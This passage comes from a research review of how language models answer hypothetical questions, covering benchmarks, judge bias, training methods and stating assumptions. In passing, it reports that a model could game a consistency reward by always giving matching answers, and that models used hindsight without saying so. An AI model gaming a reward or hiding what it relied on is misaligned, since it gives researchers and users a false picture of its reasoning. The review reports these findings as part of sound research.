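Wang and colleagues describe the process score as a measure of coherence and textual support, and acknowledge that it doesn't measure whether a causal link is true. An answer could claim that without smartphones people would have read more newspapers, and that this would have prevented the 2008 financial crisis. Both links could count as supported because the text states them. The rubric score should catch some absurd claims, but GPT-5.4 has no answer key to check them against.

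The process score also depends on how explicitly a model writes. GPT-5.4 extracted the links from the answers, then rejected 34% to 46% of the causal ones, depending on the model being tested. Its instructions were to reject links by default, and whenever the connection was only implicit. People who checked a sample of the extracted links considered about nine in ten valid. Many of the rejected links may therefore be reasonable inferences that the model left implicit.

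The automatic scores follow human judgement fairly closely. When people graded answers with the same method, their final scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the automatic ones and 0.94 with each other. Length made little difference, since asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its final score by less than a point. Answers that only restated the question scored 6.

OpenAI develops both the judge, GPT-5.4, and the highest-scoring model, GPT-5.5. To check whether this biased the scores, Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 regrade all six models. The ranking was identical, and final scores changed by 0.6 points on average and 1.6 at most. Claude Sonnet 5 gave GPT-5.5 a slightly higher score than GPT-5.4 had, and gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a slightly lower one. GPT-5.5's lead therefore doesn't come from a judge biased toward its developer's models. The two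 judges could still share other biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that spell out every connection.

The same six models scored 90% to 93% on IfQA, an older set of hypothetical questions with short, fixed answers. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on WhatIfBench, where a 65 doesn't mean that 35% of the answer was wrong, so they don't show that models can handle short chains and fail on long ones. The rankings are more informative. Qwen3-Max came first on IfQA and fifth on WhatIfBench, so success with short questions is a poor guide to how well a model explains a long chain of consequences.

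### When research has found the answer

Researchers have independently established the answers to some real what-if questions. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, collected 40 public policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had measured. Of the results, 21 are counterintuitive, 13 are what most people would expect, and 6 could plausibly have gone either way. In one counterintuitive case, Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because the fine made lateness feel like a service they had paid for.

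For 26 of the policies, the model chooses whether some outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy. The expected answer for late collections is a decrease. The four models averaged 98.7% on yes-or-no questions about the other 14 policies, but this figure means little because the correct answer to all 14 is no.

On the questions with three options, the models averaged 69%, with large differences between them.

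| Model | All 26 policies | The 8 with counterintuitive results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% |

The paper's main finding is that step-by-step reasoning helps less when the true result is surprising. Such reasoning raised accuracy by 27 points on policies with expected results and by 14 points on those with counterintuitive ones. Yanjie He concludes that models know the relevant research but can't fully overcome their first intuition. In support, the paper reports that models did no better on policies whose studies had more citations. But all 40 cases were chosen because they are prominent, so this is weak evidence that the models knew the results.

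Across all the prompts, the models did about equally well on expected results (68%) and counterintuitive ones (69%), which is hard to explain if intuition is the main problem. Many errors may come from how the question is posed. Even a model that has the correct finding, that the fines made lateness worse, must reverse the effect because the question takes the fines away. When the right answer was an increase, 72% of the wrong answers were a decrease, which is what skipping this step would produce. The question also leaves unclear what the outcome should be compared with. Without the fines there would have been fewer late collections than there actually were, but about as many as before the policy. A model that used the earlier period for comparison would answer "no significant change", and the test would mark it wrong.

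Accuracy on the three-option questions also fell from 72% to 34% when the prompt added that some analysts thought the policy had had no meaningful effect. A user who mentions such an opinion in passing may get a different account of what would have happened, even though the opinion doesn't change the policy or its effects.

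## What helps models keep the right facts?

Researchers have tried to make models better at hypotheticals by training them on altered facts, checking their answers for consistency and having them write code. These methods assume that a model can learn to change one fact while holding others fixed.

### Can a language model learn this at all?

In *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) tested a very simple version of the skill by training small networks from scratch on lists of number pairs. Every pair in a list follows the rule y = βx + u, where the slope β is the same for the whole list and the noise u differs from pair to pair. The network isn't shown β or u. After the list, it receives a pointer to one of the pairs and a new value of x, and has to give the y that this pair would have had with that x.

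Suppose a short list contains (1, 2.5), (3, 7) and (4, 7.5), the slope is 2, and a user asks what y would have been in the second pair if x had been 5. The noise in that pair was 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so the answer is 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A network that worked out the slope but ignored the noise would answer 10, the figure for an average pair, which is the same mistake as telling the shop owner 32.5. The right answer also equals 7 + 2 × (5 − 3), so the network can copy the original y and adjust it without calculating the noise.

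All four kinds of network in the study learned the task. A transformer similar to GPT-2 made the smallest errors and needed the fewest pairs. When the researchers removed attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer copy material from earlier in its prompt, its errors were as large as if it had always guessed the overall average. Networks with more layers did better, as did networks trained on a wider variety of lists.

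So the basic design of language models doesn't rule this skill out. But these networks had an easy version of the problem. The pointer identified which case the question was about, the prompt contained everything they had to keep, and nothing they had learned earlier contradicted it. In the Paris question, both the fact to override and the fact to keep come from training.

### A fee nobody mentions

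The model has to infer the noise in those pairs from what happened and then keep it, as with U in the shop's equations. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that many tests of counterfactual reasoning don't require this inference because they state every relevant fact. In their own tests, they leave one out. In one problem, catering trays cost $68 each, plus a service fee per tray whose amount isn't given, and the caterer takes 14% off the price of the trays before adding the fees. Given that six trays cost $353.88 in total, the model has to work out what eleven would have cost.

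Without fees, six trays come to 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88. That leaves $3 in fees, or 50 cents a tray, so eleven trays would have cost 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78.

GPT-4o solved 93.1% of such problems when the text stated the hidden amount and 68.6% when it didn't. Some drop is expected because the second version requires extra algebra. But in similar problems about computer programs, models sometimes assumed a value for the hidden number instead of working it out. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls an imagined alternative without a sound inference about the background "conditional generation with causal language attached".

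Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small models on short programs with a hidden value. The model sees the code, one input and its output, and has to work out what a different input would have produced. The researchers can check the answer by running the code. If several hidden values fit the output, the model has to list every possible result.

They compared two kinds of training. In one, a model imitated the written reasoning of a stronger model. In the other, reinforcement learning, it made many attempts at each question and received a reward for correct answers. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B got the answer exactly right.

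| Programs in the test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| With three hidden values | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| With a kind of loop absent from training | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Reinforcement learning with only code as training data also improved accuracy on word problems like the one about catering, whereas imitation reduced it. Even the better-trained model failed more than nine times in ten on programs with unfamiliar loops, partly because it made calculation errors while following the right plan.

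This training reduces one form of over-editing, in which a model replaces the particular circumstances of a case with typical or invented ones. But the problems include an instruction to keep everything else unchanged, so the model never has to decide which facts to keep. The study didn't test ordinary what-if requests, where that decision is often the hardest part.

### Changing a premise and changing it back

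*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called *double counterfactual consistency*, which needs no answer key. A model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. If the first and third answers differ, the model starts over. In the paper's experiments, getting a match took about four attempts on average.

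Suppose a user asks which mountain would be highest if Everest were 1,000 metres lower, and the model answers K2. The model then lowers K2 by 1,000 metres as well and answers Kangchenjunga. After restoring K2's height, it should answer K2 again. If it still answers Kangchenjunga, it hasn't fully undone the second change, which is a small case of leakage.

However, matching answers can all be wrong. A model that answers "Everest" all three times passes the check even though it has ignored the user's supposition. The method can therefore filter out answers when the model switches between the supposition and the actual world, but not when it always answers from the actual world.

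Lin and colleagues tried the method on six small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. It generally raised accuracy on school maths problems with an added condition or irrelevant information, but Qwen models got worse at the problems with irrelevant information. The worked examples in the prompt apparently disrupted the Qwen models' usual way of reasoning, and they improved when the researchers removed the examples. On altered programming problems, the Llama models improved and the others tended to get worse.

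The researchers also used agreement between the two answers as a reward in training, with slightly larger gains on the maths problems. But a model can earn this reward by learning that the two answers should always be the same, and the researchers had to stop training early to prevent this. They tested only maths and code, so it is unclear whether the method would help with a question about smartphones, where two good answers can differ.

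### Writing the rules as code

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, studied reversion in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The game's rules are blocks of text on the board that the player can rearrange. "Wall is Stop" makes walls solid, while "Wall is You" turns the walls into the player's character.

Xu and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to two possible next words, one that fitted the current rule and one that fitted the model's usual associations. When the rules were in English, Llama 3 70B favoured its usual associations by 0.18, a stronger bias than the 8B version's, but when the rules were in code, it favoured the current rule by 0.29. They conclude that larger models have stronger associations with words like "wall", and that code suppresses them. But larger models weren't always worse in actual play. When choosing moves directly, Qwen2.5 72B solved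 3 of 45 levels with counterintuitive rules, and the 7B version solved 1.

They then trained the 7B model to turn each board into a short program that describes how objects behave under the current rules. A separate search program uses this description to find the moves. The training examples came in pairs with the same board but contradictory rules, so the model couldn't get both right without reading the rules. After this training, it solved 34 of the 45 counterintuitive levels, compared with 27 after training without the pairs. On 45 levels whose rules matched common sense, it solved 42, compared with 40 without the pairs. The pairs therefore seem to help mainly by keeping the model from reverting to common sense, although seven levels is a small difference on which to base that conclusion.

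Code could also help models work out the consequences of a hypothetical, because a program can calculate some facts from others. Suppose we enter the Eiffel Tower's city and each city's country, and the program calculates the tower's country from these. If we move Paris to Italy, the tower moves too and nothing else changes. But if we enter "the tower is in France" as a separate fact, the tower stays in France. Whoever writes the program still has to decide which facts depend on which.

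In *Baba Is You*, the rules on the board largely settle which facts a model should hold fixed. Xu and colleagues tested only this game, and a user who asks about a world without smartphones doesn't give the model a set of rules like that.

### Altered tables, texts and graphs

In *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow altered facts spread over several sources. Each of their 10,130 questions comes with a table, a passage of text and a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. They changed a fact in each source, and the model has to combine all three to answer. For example, the table might give London as the capital of France, the passage might put London in the USA, and the graph might contain a false fact about the USA.

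Models that gave the right answer didn't always follow the altered facts in their reasoning. GPT-5 gave the expected answer 76.8% of the time, but its reasoning steps scored only 52.5% for agreement with the expected steps.

The training method adds adjustable vectors that link the three sources, and it treats the sources alike regardless of their order. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 49.3% to 90.7%. Two other ways of fine-tuning the model on the same data reached nearly 88%, so most of the improvement came from practice with this kind of question. The untrained model's accuracy ranged from 45% to 54% depending on the order of the sources, but after training with the new method it varied by less than 0.2 points.

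The training reduces reversion, but the prompt contains every fact the model needs. A model could therefore answer every question correctly while ignoring everything it had learned about the world, and then fail the question about the Eiffel Tower. Chu and colleagues didn't test for this or use ordinary what-if requests.

### What obedience can cost

Training on altered documents teaches a model to rely on the prompt when it conflicts with the model's memory. For this purpose, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains a model mostly on questions whose documents contradict what it knows. Such training is useful to a company that wants answers based on its own files.

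A hypothetical also requires the model to recall facts the prompt doesn't mention, and this training doesn't reward that. If the prompt always contains the answer, a model that relies on the prompt for everything scores as well as one that works out which facts the premise affects, and relying on the prompt is easier to learn. Yamin and colleagues saw a similar shortcut in their small networks, which learned to repeat whatever the premise introduced, even when it was irrelevant.

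A prompt can also change how a model represents a familiar word. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced the name of a treatment in medical evidence with "toaster". After about six mentions, Qwen2.5 7B's internal activity at that word resembled its activity for real treatments. Ordinary medical text of similar length did not have this effect. The test covered one word in one small model, and a prompt doesn't erase anything from a model's weights. But a user who asks "What if toasters cured pneumonia?" presumably still wants the model to keep other facts about toasters fixed, such as that they make toast.

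Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, use a simple formula that shows how a test can miss this cost:

gain in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

Han and colleagues study a different task, in which a model reads hypothetical variations of a case to reconsider its answer about the real one. But the formula applies here too. A method that corrects 20 answers in 100 and spoils 12 that were right has a net gain of 8. If every test question depends on the premise, the spoiled answers could go undetected and the measured gain could be much larger. Han and colleagues penalise spoiled answers during training and include examples where the model should keep its original answer.

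For hypotheticals, this would mean asking where the Eiffel Tower is after moving Paris, and again after moving New York instead. Such examples may not be enough if they are added late in training, because Yamin and colleagues got good results only when they included counterfactual questions from the start. A fair test should also use open-ended questions like those Wang and colleagues collected from public forums, with separate scores for following the premise and for keeping unaffected facts.

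### Stating assumptions or asking

A model needs no new training to begin by stating what changes and what stays the same. *FLEx* (2026), a study of adding short explanations to prompts, includes a question from CounterBench where this might have helped. In the question, Blorn causes Fizo, either of them causes Plim, and Plim leads through two more steps to Jext. The model is told that Plim has occurred and must decide whether Jext would have occurred without Fizo.

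The model reasoned that Blorn must have occurred and that Blorn causes Fizo, so "Fizo would still occur". But according to the correction, the question is about *preventing* Fizo, so the model had used Fizo's cause to cancel the supposition. Blorn can still cause Plim when Fizo is prevented, so Jext occurs. If the model had first written "Blorn still happens, but something stops Fizo", the contradiction would have been easy to spot.

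Stating assumptions also lets the user correct them, but models don't often do so unprompted. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge one, but they rarely express uncertainty when answering it. They are even less likely to ask for clarification or say that information is missing when the prompt includes retrieved documents. Developers may therefore need to tell models explicitly to state their assumptions.

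Asking the user is sometimes better, but it takes their time. According to OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), a model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. Trivial questions may be "better if stated as an assumption that the user can correct". The model should usually attempt the task unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, the request is completely unclear or there is too little information.

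When a model asks a clarifying question, it should probably ask about the user's purpose. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models in a building task. People usually asked about details they needed for the task, such as the colour or orientation of the blocks, and less often about ambiguous wording. For a request about doubled gravity, "Is this for a game or an astronomy class?" is more useful than "Do you mean G or g?", which many users couldn't answer.

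A model that asks a clarifying question still needs to state its other assumptions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that such questions can make users feel better understood and more willing to accept a recommendation, even when it still has problems. A user who has just said the question is for a game may not notice that the model also changed the planet's atmosphere.

For most everyday hypotheticals, one or two sentences are enough. Suppose the shop owner asks, "What if we had advertised last week?" and the model knows the equations and the week's sales. It could reply:

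> Sales would have been about 52 instead of 32. I'm assuming the weather would have been just as warm and whatever else made the week so good would have happened anyway. If you're picturing a cold week, which is when you normally advertise, sales would have been about 47.

The reply gives the more likely reading first and mentions only the assumptions that affect the figure. It doesn't list the shop's prices, staff or location, because the owner would expect these to stay the same. It includes the last sentence because the other reading gives a different figure. If the owner had asked only whether advertising would have paid, the model could have left that sentence out.

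The model should interrupt to ask a question if a wrong guess would have larger consequences. For example, if the owner asked it to book a year of advertising based on the estimate, it should first check whether the shop would now advertise in warm weeks too.

No study seems to have tested whether stating assumptions makes answers to hypotheticals more accurate. A model might also state one assumption and use another, as the forecasting models used hindsight without mentioning it. But if the reply includes the assumption that the weather stayed warm, the owner can at least notice when the next paragraph describes a cold week.
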